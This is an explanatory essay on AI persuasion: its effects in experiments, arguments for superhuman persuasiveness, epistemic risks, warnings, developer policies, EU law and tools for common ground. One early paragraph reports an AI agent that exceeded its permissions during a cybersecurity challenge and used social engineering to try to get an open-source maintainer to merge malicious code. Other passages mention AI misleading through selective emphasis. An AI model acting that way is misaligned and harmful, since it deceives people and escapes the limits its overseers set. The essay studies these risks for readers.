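A persuader that people use regularly can have a considerable effect even if it doesn't change anyone's mind permanently. Barnes points out that it only has to bring people back before the effect wears off. Suppose one conversation moves the resident by 10 points, and a third of that shift remains after a month. If she has such a conversation every month and each adds another 10 points, her total shift will settle at 15 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. With weekly conversations, the shift just after each one would settle at about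 44 points, though that is probably far too high because arguments lose their force when people have heard them before.

Some people who expect superhuman persuasion argue that an AI would only have to combine what different people can already do. Suppose ten speakers each appeal to a different tenth of the public. An AI that could recognise and imitate the style that suits each person would win over everybody, even if it persuaded each of them no better than the right speaker would. The evidence for this is weak so far, because in the levers study, giving models personal information about the people they were talking to made them only slightly more persuasive.

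AI agents may also try to influence people without anyone telling them to. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond what it was allowed to do while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering (deceiving people to get around security) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident doesn't show superhuman skill, but an agent like this only has to persuade one person with the right access.

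### Persuading people by offering them good deals

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that AI could become more persuasive than any person without deceiving anyone. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. If an AI is better than any person at finding actions that benefit both its user and its operator, it will be more persuasive even if it never lies. Binder calls this a lower bound on AI's persuasiveness, because deception could only add to it.

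Suppose one councillor in the invented city sits on the transport committee but would prefer planning, while another sits on planning but would prefer transport. An AI that knows this suggests a swap. Both councillors gain, and both now owe the AI's operator a favour, such as a vote on the driving charge. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might swap, and a group of a million contains about 500 billion, far more than a human could consider.

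Binder's historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The job had almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. He also exchanged votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him anyway.

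Each deal like this can benefit the person who makes it, even if the deals together leave everyone worse off. Say that 100 residents can each gain £50 from a deal with an AI, but every deal gives the AI's operator more power, which costs each resident £1. A resident who refuses gives up £50 to avoid £1 of harm. If all 100 accept, each gains £50 from their own deal but loses £100 from all the deals combined.

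Binder thinks competition could help, because rival AIs would have to make better offers. But an AI that finds slightly better deals could use the proceeds to find still better ones, until it had no serious rivals.

Binder is right that persuasion doesn't need deception, but the lower bound depends on how many good deals people have missed. Johnson found so many because the Senate assigned committee seats largely by seniority, which left many senators on the wrong committees. An AI would find fewer where brokers and markets have already made the obvious trades. It would also have to learn what people privately want and be able to deliver what it promised, as Johnson could because of the post he held.

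The argument also works better for actions than for beliefs. A councillor who votes for the driving charge in return for a committee seat may still think it is a bad policy. An operator who wanted a million voters to support the charge would need to offer each of them something, even though one voter's support is worth very little. Deals are therefore more likely to give an AI influence over legislatures and companies than over public opinion, although people who run institutions can affect what the public hears.

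No experiment has tested Binder's claim. Researchers could ask AI systems and experienced human negotiators to arrange swaps for the same group of workers who want to exchange shifts, then compare how many swaps each arranges and whether the workers are still satisfied a month later.

### Reasons to expect a limit

The most obvious limit on AI's persuasiveness is attention, since few people replied to campaign chatbots and even fewer kept talking. This affects AI that has to approach strangers more than an advisor that people already consult every day.

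People also discount sources that want something from them. Barnes argues that evolution selected against people who were easy to manipulate, so an untrusted stranger should have few easy ways to control someone. MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that sought methods of mind control, had little success, though Barnes does not think it was especially well run. This is a good reason to doubt that any sentence could control whoever reads it. The argument applies less to an AI that has helped someone for years, because people also evolved to listen to those who have been reliable.

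Many political beliefs are tied to people's groups and interests, which arguments hardly change. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. People may also express a belief mainly to show which group they belong to. A persuader could instead try to influence people through their group. Linch considers it a form of persuasion to change what people think others will do. His example is telling a general that all the other generals support a coup. If each general believes this, it may come true, even if none has changed their mind about the government.

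Sceptics also question whether extraordinary human persuaders exist. Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly in very different circumstances, so the famous ones may mostly have been the right person at the right time. If luck explains their success, there may be little skill for AI to surpass. But an AI can make many attempts at once and keep the approach that works, so it would depend less on luck than a person with one career.

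Rival AIs could answer each other's arguments. A resident whose chatbot favours the driving charge could ask another chatbot for the best objections. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* questions whether the truth would reliably win such an exchange. People often stick with what those around them believe, and an AI can mislead without saying anything false that a rival could expose, by emphasising some evidence and ignoring the rest. Rival AIs also help only if someone independent controls them. *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025) argues that some fears about persuasive AI are overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors will dominate the arguments a society uses to discuss moral and political questions.

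Finally, larger models have been only modestly more persuasive. The levers study found a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with an average effect of 9.4 points. If that trend continued, doubling the average effect through size alone would take about a million times more computation. A Bocconi University study found that size mattered even less for single written messages of about 200 words. Larger models seemed more persuasive only because they were more likely to produce a clear message on the right topic, and the best models already did that nearly every time.

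Conversations may not have the same limit as short messages, because a model can respond to objections. Post-training also mattered more than model size in the levers study. The flat trend is therefore good evidence that making models bigger will not by itself quickly make them more persuasive, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a company deliberately trained a model to persuade.

### How persuasive is AI now?

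In October 2026, Linch estimated for Forethought that AI was more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. This estimate seems to contradict the experiments. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) called the results of the contest with experts "definitive".

Much of the difference arises because Linch's estimate also covers abilities that a short text conversation does not test. In December, Linch added a separate estimate for experiments, which put AI between the professional level and the best humans.

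Besides the lack of visible real-world effects, Linch points out that people whose jobs depend on persuasion seem to use LLMs about as much as other office workers, whereas software engineers, whose work AI does well, use them far more. This is useful evidence because sales teams have a strong incentive to adopt anything that works, but it is indirect. A salesperson may avoid AI even if it argues better, because customers want to deal with a person or the company worries about false promises.

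There are also reasons to think the estimate may be too low. Linch notes that published studies lag behind the newest models, and that researchers find it hard, for practical and ethical reasons, to bring out a model's full persuasive ability. A better estimate would need experiments on tasks that professionals are paid to do, such as winning a contract over several months.

### If an AI could convince you of anything

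A sufficiently persuasive AI would create a problem even for people it never deceived. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, but may not become reliably truthful. If so, finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

Philosophers call such a problem an undercutting defeater. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* explains that it attacks the connection between a premise and a conclusion. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees, you have a reason to think the room is at 20 degrees. If you learn the thermometer is stuck, you lose that reason, although the room may still be at that temperature.

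Suppose a resident is 50% sure that the driving charge would cut traffic, and then someone convinces her that it would. Her confidence should then depend on how likely that person was to convince her if the claim were true, compared with if it were false. The persuaders in this table would argue for the claim either way.

| Who convinced her | Chance of convincing her if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | How sure she should be |
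|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary speaker | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A very strong persuader | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| A persuader who never fails | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| An unknown source, with a 30% chance of being the one who never fails | 86% | 44% | 66% |

An ordinary speaker is four times as likely to convince her of a true claim as of a false one, so when one convinces her, her odds go from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. A persuader who never fails would convince her either way, so being convinced gives her no evidence. In the last row, the possibility that such a persuader wrote an argument weakens every argument from an unknown source, including honest ones. It would be hard to act on this calculation, because someone who has just been convinced doesn't feel only 50% sure.

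An honest AI can still be a useful source, however persuasive it is. If the AI that never fails to persuade argued only for what it believed, and was right 90% of the time, the resident should be 90% sure of whatever it told her. But her confidence would come from its track record, not from how convincing she found its arguments.

The problem can also arise well before any AI is that persuasive. When Jones and colleagues gave people no feedback on the answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. If both kinds of assistant were equally common, only 44% of the answers people were persuaded to accept would be right. Many people found the questions hard, so the figure would differ for other subjects.

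*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns that such systems could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. Someone who dislikes the driving charge could always get an excellent argument against it, whatever the facts.

Independent checks can restore the evidence. Suppose the resident looks up what happened to traffic in another city with a similar charge, and the figures will support the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A supportive result should make her 80% sure the claim is true, however persuasive the AI was, and a second one from an unrelated city should make her 94% sure.

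This works only if the AI did not choose the city. If it could search ten cities and show her one where traffic fell, it would find one 89% of the time even if the claim were false, so seeing that city should leave her only 53% sure the claim is true. A computer-checked mathematical proof is different, because the checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are.

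## What could make AI's influence on public debate safer or more useful?

People who can check a claim for themselves have some protection against a persuasive AI, but nobody has time to check everything. Warnings, the law, or the companies that train and run chatbots could provide further protection. These protections address different problems. For example, a warning may prepare someone for an AI persuader, but it won't correct an AI advisor's mistakes. AI could also improve public debate directly by helping people who disagree understand each other.

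### Warning people before they talk to an AI

The best evidence for warnings comes from two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that LLMs may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that argued against their existing opinion or, if they were near the middle, for a randomly chosen side.

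In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side it would take.

| Warning | Reduction in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, first experiment | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| General warning, second experiment | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
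| General warning plus the AI's side, second experiment | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

The warnings cut persuasion by 48% on average compared with no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI was on made no detectable difference, perhaps because they could see this for themselves after a message or two.

The experiments had no group that talked about a neutral subject, so some of the movement might have happened without any arguments. Suppose unwarned people moved by eight points and warned people by four, but each group would have moved two points anyway. The arguments then moved unwarned people by six points and warned people by two, so the warning removed two thirds of the effect rather than half. The results could instead overstate the warning's effect, because people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their mind.

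Earlier warnings were much less effective. They did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants, and telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference. The new warning may have worked better because it explained that an answer can mislead by presenting only one side. The subject may also matter, since Orchinik and Rand studied political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides and caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

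The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers asked about AI in general. They did not test whether warned people would learn less from an accurate and impartial advisor, which would be a serious drawback.

Suppose a resident of the invented city asks AI ten questions about the driving charge. Eight honest answers each move her estimate of its effects two points closer to the truth, and two slanted answers each move it two points away, so her estimate ends up 12 points closer. A warning that halved the effect of every answer would leave it six points closer, while a warning that halved the effect of only the slanted answers would leave it 14 points closer.

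A warning also has to reach people. Participants read this one immediately before the conversation, but the operator of a hidden persuader would never show users one. Schools or app stores could warn people in advance, though the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts for weeks or persists after people see the same message many times.

### What developers tell their models to do

A developer can reach every user at once by changing the model. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Under the spec, models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*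 (2026), a model should not infer such a request from what it predicts people want to hear. If training achieved this, it would remove one cause of sycophancy.

OpenAI (2025) also promised, in the "red-line" principles of its Model Spec, not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these principles are unchanged in the update.

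The 2025 version also prohibited political persuasion aimed at particular people or groups. A model could write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a user described himself and asked the model to change his mind about a candidate, it was supposed to give general arguments rather than tailored ones. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

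This rule prevents some ugly uses but probably leaves most of AI's persuasive power available. Personalisation added little to persuasion in the levers study, so a campaign could do nearly as well with general arguments. OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibited political campaigning and mass-producing political messages. The company can enforce that only if it notices what its customers are doing, and it has no control over people who run open models on their own computers.

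Refusing to discuss politics at all would be easier to enforce. OpenAI rejected this in the 2025 version, arguing that avoiding a polarising topic is a kind of agenda because it implicitly favours the status quo. Refusal would also take away a useful way to learn about politics, since people in the AI Security Institute's experiments became better informed when they asked chatbots about political issues.

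The largest gap concerns businesses that build on OpenAI's models. In one example from the 2025 version, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it, though OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI says it lets developers and users direct its models, even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. But an instruction the user doesn't know about serves the developer's freedom more than the user's.

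Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses can restrict what Claude does, but they cannot direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, without pretending that the evidence is balanced when it isn't.

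Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

Neither approach guarantees that a model behaves as its developer wants. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon after the constitution, still promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to. Telling a model to be accurate helps, but an operator would find it harder to bypass training for accuracy.

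### Testing for political balance

A test of political balance needs a measurable definition of fairness. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. For example, one request might be to argue for a driving charge and the other to argue against it. An AI grader checks whether the model helped equally well with both, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing. At the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

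OpenAI had published a different test the month before, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and others emotionally loaded. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on loaded ones. From a sample of real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. But most conversations aren't political. If about 4% are, as Zu found in a different set of conversations, as many as one in 400 political replies could show signs of bias.

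These tests can catch a model that writes eloquently for one party and grudgingly for the other. They are less suited to finding a slant in ordinary help, such as explaining or editing a post. Grok 4 scored high for even-handedness, but a later version of Grok favoured pro-life posts in the audit of X's explanations. Anthropic's test also covers only single replies, so it would miss a model that gradually gives in to a persistent user. And an AI grader may miss a bias it shares with the model it is grading.

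Equal treatment is also different from accuracy. Suppose good studies agree that charging people to drive cuts traffic. A model that writes equally convincing essays for and against that claim is even-handed, but it could leave people less informed than a model that states the evidence plainly.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model answering a factual question should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should usually give context without taking a stance, although it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Many political questions mix facts and values, so a good test of a model's replies would score the two separately, checking factual claims against the best evidence and asking people from each side whether the reply described their values fairly.

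### When is persuasion a dangerous capability?

Developers also test new models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They disagree about whether persuasion should count as one of these abilities.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The company then has to consider additional safeguards. A chatbot that moved millions of people one point towards its owner's view might never reach the threshold, even though a shift of that size could decide a close referendum.

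OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in April 2025. Its original framework had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. The revised framework focuses on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

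The media scholar Courtney Radsch objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular people, including children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's reasoning fits the evidence that AI persuasion has been weak outside experiments, and a framework about sudden disasters is poorly suited to slow shifts in public opinion. But the old persuasion category also gave OpenAI a reason to test each new model's persuasiveness before release and publish the result. The company's comparisons with users of r/ChangeMyView came from those tests. Without regular results, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether persuasive ability is growing quickly.

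### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that harm people by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation.

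Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They apply more easily to a chatbot that frightens an elderly user into handing over savings than to one that slants its answers about a driving charge. To penalize the slanted answers, a regulator would have to show that they changed people's decisions and that supporting or opposing the charge did those people significant harm.

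Developers of general-purpose models have had further duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code three months after it stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework. Anthropic and Google signed too, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

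The Act presumes that a model poses such "systemic" risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Llama 3.1-8B, which became about as persuasive as a much larger model in the levers study, took less than a tenth of that. So the companies with the largest models have to assess manipulation, but a group that turns a small open model into a persuader could avoid that duty.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that these rules probably don't cover slanted edits and explanations of people's posts. The Act requires developers to document how they test their models, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted editing or disclose it. The researchers also doubt that such a slant would count as a systemic risk, because the Act's examples concern illegal, false or discriminatory content.

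The Act's labelling rules leave a similar gap. They require disclosure of deepfakes, but cover AI-generated text only if somebody publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, the text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An ordinary user who accepts an AI's edit to a post would rarely have to disclose it.

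The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public debate, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. A court might accept that slanted edits create such a risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues say that researchers would first have to show that the edits harm public debate. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU can enforce its rules effectively while large technology companies resist them. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data.

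### Helping groups find common ground

The best-known attempt to use AI constructively in public debate is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free and equal discussion can lead to agreement. People in the UK were put in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question. An LLM drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the LLM revised it.

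More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system did not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that driving charges never cut traffic, it could write a false statement that they all liked.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews other projects of this kind. One used GPT-4 to write statements that would represent a group's range of opinion and to predict how much each person would agree with them. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Other researchers have trained LLMs to predict how a person would vote, so that the model could take part in decisions on the person's behalf.

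Lazar and Manuali want to keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that taking part in democracy has value beyond its results, and that people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures for settling them. Suppose the invented city's council replaced a vote on the driving charge with an AI's prediction of what residents would accept. The prediction might match the result of a vote, but residents who lost would have no vote count to check and no chance to persuade their neighbours first. Lazar and Manuali see more promise in using LLMs to support informal debate, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

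### Notes, rephrasing and summaries

X's Community Notes already combines AI writing with human judgement. Volunteers propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other rate it as helpful. Since 2025, X has let developers' AI systems propose notes as well, but people still rate them.

An earlier study suggests that AI can write notes with wide appeal. Soham De and colleagues had an LLM combine several existing notes on the same post into one, and participants preferred the result to the best existing note about 75% of the time. A note that appeals to both sides can still be false, but people with different politics have to approve a note before everyone sees it, a safeguard that Grok's direct replies lack. This safeguard would weaken if AI proposed more notes than volunteers could read carefully, or if volunteers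 asked the same AI how to rate them.

AI can also help people in the middle of an argument. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans for *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant. Before some of that person's messages went out, the assistant suggested three alternatives, which restated the other person's point, acknowledged their view or made the message more polite. People could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their original words, and they accepted a suggestion two thirds of the time.

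The benefits went mainly to the other person in the chat. When the assistant made at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation's quality four points higher than people in chats without an assistant did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents, and about six points higher in chats long enough for four suggestions. The six-point figure is less certain because only 44% of participants had chats that long. The assistant had no effect on participants' views about gun laws, which reassured the researchers because they wanted to improve the conversation without taking a side.

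When researchers contacted participants again almost three months later, the benefits had disappeared. A tool like this may therefore have to be used in most political conversations to make a lasting difference. It could then slant what people say, as the biased writing assistants could, so somebody would need to keep checking its suggestions for political lean.

In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) added AI-generated summaries to simulated social media discussions in two experiments. People who saw the summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the discussions. Their comments did not become systematically more toxic or negative, but they did become closer in meaning to the summary.

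Even a good summary of a debate may reduce engagement. That could be harmless if people only skip repetitive replies, but it could also mean that fewer people hear about a neighbour's unusual experience. The summary could also narrow the debate to the points it mentions. A platform could test a summary that ends with points few people have raised, but it would have less reason to do so if it earns money from engagement.

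### One standard or many advisors?

Rules that apply to every chatbot would protect people who do not know which one to trust. They could also make chatbots more alike. If regulators rewarded high scores on a single test of balance, companies would train their models to pass it, and any mistake in how the test defines the political centre would spread to every model. Whoever wrote the test would also gain influence over what chatbots tell the public, as the US government may have done by requiring neutrality in the models it buys.

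Letting each company choose its own approach also has drawbacks. People could pick a chatbot that flatters their party, and a company could hide the political instructions it gives its chatbot. But independent advisors are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Common rules reduce this diversity less if they cover how companies operate rather than which answers their models give. The rules could require all companies to publish their system prompts, let researchers test their models and report how they check for manipulation. Chatbots from two companies that followed these rules could still disagree about the driving charge, which would give a resident who asked both a reason to look into it further.
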